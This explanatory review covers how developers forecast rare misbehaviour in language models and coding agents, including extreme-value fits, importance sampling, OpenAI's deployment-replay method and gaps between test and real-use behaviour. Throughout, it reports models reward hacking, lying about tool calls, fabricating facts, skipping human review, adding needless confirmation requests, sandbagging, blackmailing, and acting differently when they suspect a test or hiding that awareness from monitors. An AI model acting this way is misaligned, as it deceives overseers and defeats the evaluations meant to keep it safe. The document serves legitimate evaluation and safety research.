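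The errors for misaligned choices look very small partly because they are measured in orders of magnitude. If the true probability is 80% and the forecast is 70%, the error is only 0.06 orders of magnitude. Measured as a difference in probability, the average error was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the bell curve. But developers most need a forecast when no tested prompt has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the line had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Choosing an option in a written dilemma is also different from acting through tools. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided every shortcut in written dilemmas but cheated on coding tasks.

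Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes forecasts for millions of queries based on a few thousand. But Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for the worst query only up to 90,000 queries, and forecasts of at least one bad answer only up to 500,000, which they reached by reusing queries. The ten-million row in the invented example is far beyond both ranges.

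The forecasts were also used to predict which of two models would find the more effective attack for the same cost. They were correct in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time. They are therefore more useful to an evaluator who only needs to detect large differences.

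### Queries unlike those in the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and target queries from the same source. In real use, people may ask about different things or phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

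Reweighting can correct for a changed mix of familiar queries, but it becomes fragile when the forecast depends on a handful of extreme scores. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, two score distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount at the extreme end. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, the average squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the researchers took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the target prompts from the others.

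A forecast can fail even without a distribution shift if the sample is missing a rare kind of query. Suppose one repository in 10,000 contains an administrator's key that makes skipping review much easier. A sample of 1,000 repositories has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but ten million repositories would contain about 1,000. A line fitted to the ordinary repositories gives no information about the agent's behavior in the others, even if it fits the sample closely.

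Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the method can err in either direction by dividing the forecast error into parts. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' results. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast may be too high or too low. If the sample lacks a kind of high-risk query, the forecast will be too low.

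Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, underestimating the risk. They don't establish how much of the error came from missing kinds of prompt and how much from curvature. Real prompts are probably more varied than Jones and colleagues' queries, which a model generated from a common template.

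Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly used a small sample of queries to forecast the highest scores in a large set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. They also limited the training so that it couldn't improve the forecast simply by making the model riskier. In the password game, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training set has to include the rare kinds of query, so the training can't improve forecasts for kinds that nobody has collected.

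### From single answers to whole runs

Multiplying the risk of a single step by the number of steps can underestimate the risk of a whole run, because each of an agent's decisions depends on what happened before. Suppose the coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance of skipping review at each step of a normal run. Over 200 steps, that makes about 0.02%. Now suppose that in one run out of 100, an early tool call returns an empty reply, and the chance at each later step rises to one in 1,000. Such a run has about an 18% chance of a failure, which adds 0.18 percentage points to the overall rate, bringing it to about 0.2%. An evaluator who measured only steps from normal runs would underestimate the rate by a factor of ten.

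The extreme value method can avoid this error by treating the whole run as the unit. Each starting situation then has one probability of failure, which covers everything that might happen during the run. The steps within a run can depend on each other as long as the starting situations are independent.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested such forecasts on a simple agent trained by reinforcement learning to cross a grid and avoid traps. They scored each layout by the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result over the whole run. From a sample of 96 layouts, they forecast the worst score among 1,920, when only about 0.15% of layouts had many traps. Training the agent for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, about the same as training it to perform better. After a further correction based on earlier forecast errors, the reduction was a factor of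 52 with predictability training and 26 with performance training. The grid was small enough to calculate each score exactly, which is impossible for an agent working in a code repository.

For language models, the main alternative to exact calculation is importance sampling. Evaluators make an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and give each bad output the weight

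w = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

Angell and colleagues altered models by shifting their internal activity toward harmful answers, then used the altered models' answers to estimate how often the originals fail. If an altered model produces a certain bad answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 of these samples matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones.

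They also used these estimates to predict the worst probability among new queries, with good results. That test was easier than Jones and colleagues' tests because the new set was only a little more than twice as large as the original, and almost every request had rewordings in both sets. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length. They give a formula for conversations of several turns but did not test it.

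Longer outputs make the weights unstable. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that the weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios at every token. If the original model gives each token a probability only 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000. One such output can dominate the estimate, and if it doesn't appear in the sample, the estimate will be far too low. It might not appear if, for example, an altered coding agent always skips review by using the merge tool, while the original more often skips it by editing a configuration file.

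To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the rare event more often while staying close to the original model. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. However, the test used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the events were particular tokens appearing in short texts. It did not involve tool use or require judging an agent's actions, such as whether it had deleted important data.

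Importance sampling also has a practical drawback when the agent has tools. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. An altered agent that skips review 100 times as often shouldn't have access to the live repository. The company would have to run it on a copy or with simulated tools, and the estimate would apply to real use only if the agent fails about as often in real use as in the simulation.

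## Replaying real use with a model before release

Tests give better forecasts when their situations resemble those in real use. A developer replacing a model already has many such situations in the conversations people had with the old model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, in which the unreleased model answers messages from those conversations and a grader counts how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues, who developed it, then compared its forecasts with the rates in real use. Most of their evidence comes from chats in ChatGPT, and they have much less on agents that make long series of tool calls.

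### The five steps

The method needs a model Y that people already use and a candidate model X that the developer may release.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. X answers the message.
3. An automated audit searches X's answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developer settles the list of categories and the grader's instructions. The share of answers that the grader flags in each category is the forecast.
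5. If the developer releases X, the same grader labels a sample of X's real conversations, and the developer compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of some misbehaviour when X continues conversations that people had with Y, and r(X) for the rate in X's own conversations after release. The arrow points from the model that answers to the model whose conversations it continues. The forecast is that

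r(X) ≈ r(X → Y).

For example, r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate at which the grader flags answers when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2. If it flags 40 of 200,000 such answers, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

A replay estimates how often each situation occurs, u(x) in the earlier formula, from Y's users, and how likely X is to fail in it, p(x), from X's answers. The forecast will be accurate if people use X much as they used Y, and if X behaves in the replay as it would in the finished product. X gives only one answer per conversation, so the replay doesn't show how a user would respond to that answer or what X would do next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

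### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, OpenAI staff, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file.

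Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, so the rates below are for flagged answers and include the grader's mistakes.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

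The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real messages that had previously led the company's models to misbehave. To convert a test score into a rate, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. For the other, they assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

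### Predicting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts covered nine of the categories. Across those nine, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. If we include the smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

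The replay got the direction of only one large change wrong, which was in sexual content from GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89. Three of the six mistakes from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model had failed the extremism test items, so the scores could not show any change.

Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts, and the other four come from GPT-5.4. The replay got all four of the GPT-5.4 cases right, while Challenging Prompts got two. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small sample for a blinded test.

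The replay may predict whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself, because the researchers compared a replay using the new model with a replay using the old one. If a fault in the procedure doubles the rate in both replays, both rates are wrong, but the direction of change stays the same.

### Predicting the rate

Across the three forecasts and 20 categories, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

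The correlation overstates how well the replay predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The largest error is a factor of 21 for the replay and about 5 for the no-change forecast.

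The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category | No-change forecast | Replay forecast | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
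| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay's forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was almost exactly right. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but the rate rose. Eight of the eleven forecasts for harmful content were too low, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast p by

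−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)),

where N is the number of real answers the grader checked and K the number it flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value for the hypothesis that the replay was better was 0.66, which means that a result at least this favourable would occur about two thirds of the time if neither method had an advantage.

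The average depends heavily on a few categories. The replay's advantage on lying about tools nearly cancelled out its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have had almost equal scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise, so the figures for that category are less trustworthy than the others.

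Williams and colleagues found that the replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting these categories favours the replay, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all of them, and a developer can't know before release which categories they will be. In the nine categories with smaller changes, the replay had the smaller error in only three. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the success with large changes without mentioning the overall result.

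The replay did better against Challenging Prompts, with a better score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the real rates, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

For a rough estimate of how common a known problem will be, its current rate may therefore work about as well as the replay. The replay is more useful for detecting which rates are likely to change a lot and for finding problems that have no current rate.

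### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit found it in a retrospective replay of that model, so the audit would have revealed the problem before release. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

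The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Any misbehaviour that occurred in at least 3 per 100,000 answers would very probably have appeared ten or more times in that sample. The researchers assume that the audit would detect anything that appeared that often, but acknowledge that one successful retrospective detection is limited support for this assumption.

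Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast. The replay predicted 17 cases per million answers, but the actual rate was 352 per million. The replay predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a third set of answers after the release. GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations in the replay environment, which gives r(5.4 → 5.4). The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

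r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first part measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, with the model and environment unchanged. The second measures the effect of the replay environment, with the model and the source of the conversations unchanged. The two effects can cancel out. If the older conversations doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

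The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live product. They have since removed that difference.

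Changes in the conversations mattered less, though they still caused some error. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. OpenAI updated its system prompts during those weeks, so the variation may not come from users alone. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, instead of sampling from long periods as they did.

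A developer can measure the environment's effect before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. This check can reveal a faulty environment, but it may miss faults that appear only when the new model uses tools differently.

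The fifth step has proved hard to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave replay forecasts for the model, including a rate of about 56 per 100,000 for harassment, and warned that some estimates had significant biases. OpenAI then changed its procedure so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the real rates. A developer that improves its procedure therefore needs to keep the old version or rerun the old forecast with the new version.

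### Whether the model notices a replay

Replays also address the problem of models recognising tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of conventional tests.

They also looked for metagaming, where a model reasons about how people are grading or overseeing it rather than about the task itself. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the share ranged from 0.8% on a set of research questions to 76% on tasks designed to reveal reward hacking.

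Some of this contrast may come from the kind of task. GPT-5.2 often identified tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The close match between real and replayed conversations is therefore the more informative result, but it comes from chats, and replaying a chat requires reproducing much less than replaying an agent's work.

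### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to a message, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Replaying with an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the replay was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator, a second language model that stands in for the tools, as in ToolEmu. They also gave the simulator evidence about the real tools.

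The researchers tested it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who had used GPT-5.4 in Codex. They chose trajectories for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 then continued the conversations, while GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator with four aids:

- The original trajectory let the simulator return the same result for the same call, and reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
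- A copy of the code from the time of the conversation let it run commands and return their actual output, as long as they did not need the network or other outside systems.
- A database of earlier tool calls showed it what each tool's responses normally looked like.
- Read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned.

Suppose the company's old coding agent received an empty reply from the repository's checks. If the new agent runs the same checks in the replay, the simulator can return the same empty reply. But if it queries a deployment service that the old agent never used, the original trajectory is much less help.

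To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same conversation, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. With all four aids, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. Every aid the researchers tested separately helped. They also had agents revise the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result partly reflects tuning against this judge. OpenAI reports that in a later test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the replayed agent and the judge, the judge picked the simulated run 42% of the time.

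### From realistic runs to accurate rates

A simulator can pass this test and still produce a badly wrong forecast. Suppose the repository's checks return an empty reply in 1% of real runs, and the coding agent merges its change anyway in a fifth of those, or 0.2% of all real runs. A simulator that always returns a complete list of results would forecast a rate of zero. Even if the judge spotted every missing empty reply, it would have to guess between the two at random in the other 99% of comparisons, so the simulated runs would pass as real 49.5% of the time. The test measures how realistic a typical run looks, so it can miss errors in the unusual runs that a forecast of rare failures depends on.

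Comparing rates directly is more informative. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding trajectories, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars". This comparison tests the simulated environment, but not a forecast for a new model. Williams and colleagues also chart forecasts for GPT-5.5, but they don't show what happened after its release.

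OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and that nearly all of the misbehaviour would be minor. OpenAI grades severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 is conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The level 3 rate was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about a dozen cases, so even a substantial difference between two models could be hard to detect.

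The closest thing to a checked forecast for agents is OpenAI's prediction, based on the replay, that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' use of Sol, but it gives no rates that others could use to calculate the error. Some of the replayed conversations came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of Sol, so they were more like Sol's later conversations, which probably made the forecast easier.

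OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. It replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour.

All these rates depend on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI tested how the monitor handles unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing one category at a time from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. An audit limited to the highest ratings could therefore miss a serious new kind of misbehaviour, even if the replay reproduced it. The monitor would also become less reliable if future models revealed less of their intentions in their reasoning.

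### Replays by outside auditors

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could replace them. They used WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered the last message in 100,000 of these conversations.

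Predictions made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. They were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance.

The grader uses a model's private reasoning to recognise misaligned conduct, but an auditor usually can't read that reasoning. When the grader didn't have it, the average error for categories of misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

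An auditor could replay public conversations such as WildChat to estimate whether a known problem occurs in roughly ten or a thousand answers per million, but the estimate would be too imprecise to show reliably whether a rate had risen by half. Williams and colleagues checked the WildChat forecasts only against ChatGPT, so forecasts for other developers' models may be less accurate. Nobody has shown that a public collection works for agents, which would require code, files and tool responses as well as messages.

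### What old conversations can't contain

A replay can only start from situations that people have already encountered with an earlier model. Suppose the company releases its new coding agent together with a merge tool that can skip human review. No old trajectory includes a call to this tool, and the simulator's database has no response from it. Replaying any number of old trajectories would not show how often the agent uses the new option. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that replay is accurate after a major change in what a model can do.

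People also change how they use an agent when it improves. They may give it broader permissions or tasks they used to do themselves. These new uses may be rare or missing in old conversations. OpenAI therefore presents its replays of employees' coding work as an additional sign of risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety among its customers.

Longer runs are also harder to replay realistically. The new agent takes over from a point that the old agent reached, with the old agent's files and notes, whereas in real use it would start from a situation it had created itself. Suppose the new coding agent tends to save access keys in a temporary file early in a job and use them hours later, when something blocks its progress. If a replay began late in one of the old agent's jobs, that file would not exist. The finding that extra turns did not improve the forecasts comes from preliminary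 experiments and may not hold for agents that work much longer than their predecessors.

The sample can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does, but that would not help with situations absent from the old conversations.

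Finally, an agent may recognise that its tools are simulated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal an artificial environment and influence the agent's behaviour, even if the task came from real use. The near-perfect score with the GPT-5.4 judge does not rule this out. A newer agent may notice flaws that the judge missed, and it can run a command twice and compare the replies, while the judge can only read a finished record. OpenAI concludes that developers must keep checking simulated results against live use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made this comparison for agent safety tests in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

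## The same decisions compared in tests and in real use

In a study OpenAI published in November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen measured how six models behaved in a safety test for agents, then compared the results with the decisions the same models made in similar situations in real use. A replay, by contrast, runs a different model on a real conversation.

### Matching a test to real work

In the test, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or another obstacle and has to decide what to do. It succeeds if it respects the warning. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex.

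The tasks differed between the two settings, so Hsu and Arnesen matched the decisions. Suppose the coding agent finds a note in a test script that forbids anyone to run it without a colleague's approval. A matching real case might be a comment in the live repository that reserves a settings file for another team. The agent can stop in both cases, or carry on regardless. The measure is

gap = success rate in the test − success rate in the matched real cases,

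so a negative gap means that the model did worse in the test.

Infobae notes that the matching is only approximate. If the test contains a larger share of ambiguous warnings than real use does, the results can differ even though the agent behaves the same way in both. Test designers tend to choose difficult cases, so this error would usually make agents look worse in the test.

Finding the real cases can introduce another error. Warnings are easier to find in the records when the agent mentioned them than when it overlooked them. If many overlooked warnings are missing from the sample, the success rate in real use will look too high.

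Researchers can estimate such errors by including cases where no gap should appear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) does this for language models. It measures how much a model's safety score changes between two contexts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test, and it checks that the change is close to zero for harmless prompts. A similar control for coding agents could compare routine decisions that involve no warning. A large gap there would suggest that the cases were poorly matched.

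### Worse results in the test

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. A company that used any of these models' test scores to forecast how often its agent would respect real warnings would therefore have underestimated the rate by at least 10 points.

According to Infobae, the models also wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. This difference alone doesn't explain the gap, because an agent that suspects a safety test and tries to pass it should respect the warning, provided it knows what the test measures.

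In some runs, the coding agent mistook the test for one about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page to get an agent to follow them. An agent should ignore injected instructions, so if it believes that a tester planted the note in the script, it may ignore the note and run the script, which is the wrong response to a genuine warning.

Infobae reports that the model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting injections. The overall success rate was 46.1%. Even when the model guessed correctly, it failed in nearly two in five runs.

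### From correlation to cause

The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% doesn't prove that the guesses affected the decisions. Suppose half the warnings are clear and half are oddly worded. The agent respects 70% of the clear ones and 20% of the odd ones, whatever it believes about the test. It also guesses the aim correctly for 90% of the clear warnings and 10% of the odd ones. The agent then respects the warning in 65% of runs with a correct guess and 25% of the others, although the guess has no effect. A model could also decide to ignore a warning first and then call it an injection to justify the decision.

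In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's correct aim raised the rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect aim lowered the rate substantially.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers, not the agent, determined which aim it had in mind. If the tasks are the same, oddly worded warnings are equally common under each statement. The agent also read the statement before it made its decision, so the decision can't have caused the belief.

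The experiment shows that beliefs about the aim of a test can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but not that they account for the whole gap. The models already said that they were in an evaluation in more than half of ordinary test runs, so telling them this often gave them no new information. It might have a larger effect on a model that suspected nothing. Naming the correct aim also does more than correct a wrong guess, because "this test measures whether you respect warnings" is close to an instruction to respect them.

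Part of the gap could come from tests that represent real work badly. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model may believe during a test that it is in real use and still act differently in actual use. For example, a test might ask it to design a company's security systems under conditions that differ from those of the real job. The resulting difference in behavior would remain even if the model never thought about testing.

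Other work supports the more limited conclusion that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied how Qwen3-32B, an open model, responded to requests from the safety dataset FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities than when it described a test of its safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, warns that agents may take unsafe shortcuts if they think they are in a performance test, and may refuse tasks they could have completed safely if they suspect a safety test.

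The same confusion can occur in real use, where the models mentioned an evaluation in up to 23.5% of the matched cases. If the coding agent mistakes a colleague's genuine warning for a planted injection, it may do real damage.

### How well models recognise a test's purpose

Models often guess a test's aim wrongly even when they recognise the test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 at telling them apart on records of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chats, the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77. Tests of agents were apparently easier to recognise, with clues including synthetic web pages and familiar formatting.

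Needham and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a test's purpose without first saying that it was a test. It was right 84% of the time when choosing from a list of possible purposes, but just under half the time when the questions were open-ended. An agent at work doesn't get such a list, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often it would guess correctly. The models also labelled real interactions as tests too often, which fits the mentions of evaluations in the Codex records.

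These models are now old, and awareness of being tested has since become more common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Training can make a model reason more about whether it is being tested, even if nobody intends it to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Over part of that training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming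 also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" instead of "evaluation awareness" partly because a model can reason about its graders without deciding whether it is in a test. The model can also be wrong about what its graders reward. In one of their examples, a model correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, when the test actually rewards refusing dangerous ones. This is the same kind of error as mistaking a genuine warning for an injection.

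Metagaming also depended on the model's incentives. In one version of a test, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. Mentions of evaluation increased during training only in the first version.

Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in the matched real cases. The two studies used different models and definitions, but the choice of cases may also help explain the gap. Each matched case contained something like a warning or an obstacle, which a model might associate with tests. Average awareness across all traffic can therefore be low even if awareness is common in the decisions that matter most for safety.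 The same caution applies to the finding by Williams and colleagues that awareness was about as rare in replayed chats as in real ones.

### When models behave better in tests

The results for warnings surprised OpenAI because researchers usually expect the opposite. They expect a model to behave better when it detects a test, and so to look safer than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes evidence for this view, in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, which found that misaligned actions became more likely in some scenarios when it altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed much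 more often when it said it thought the situation was real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that gave two of Anthropic's models an obvious opportunity to cheat. peralice then added one line to the prompt to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

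Although this seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a statement about being evaluated changes little, the two results may be consistent, because peralice's line also hinted at the aim of the test. A benchmark of agent behaviour is likely to penalise cheating. The difference between them may also come from the models used, as the results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggest. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the environment and the change of wording because they seemed likely to reveal an effect.

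Fable 5.2 also illustrates how a test can be too optimistic. It cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of such temptations, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice tentatively thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, a forecast based on the obvious temptations would have greatly overstated its improvement over Opus 5.5.

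The effect of observation also varies with the rule at stake. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India gave ten models written dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Compliance differed between prompts that mentioned possible monitoring and prompts that ruled it out, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in this difference depended on the combination of model and value. Written dilemmas are a weak guide to actions with tools, but the variation suggests that a correction for the effect of observation, measured for one model and one kind of rule, may not work for another.

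More metagaming can also accompany worse behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of capability training with the version OpenAI released after safety training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another that tempted it to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

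### Awareness that the reasoning doesn't reveal

All these counts of awareness depend on what models write in their reasoning, so they may be too low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell why metagaming fell in the test about falsified records. The model may have started to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

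If the model made guesses it didn't state in some of Hsu and Arnesen's runs, the success rates for correct and incorrect guesses describe only the runs in which it stated one. Their experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares all the runs under each statement, whatever the model writes.

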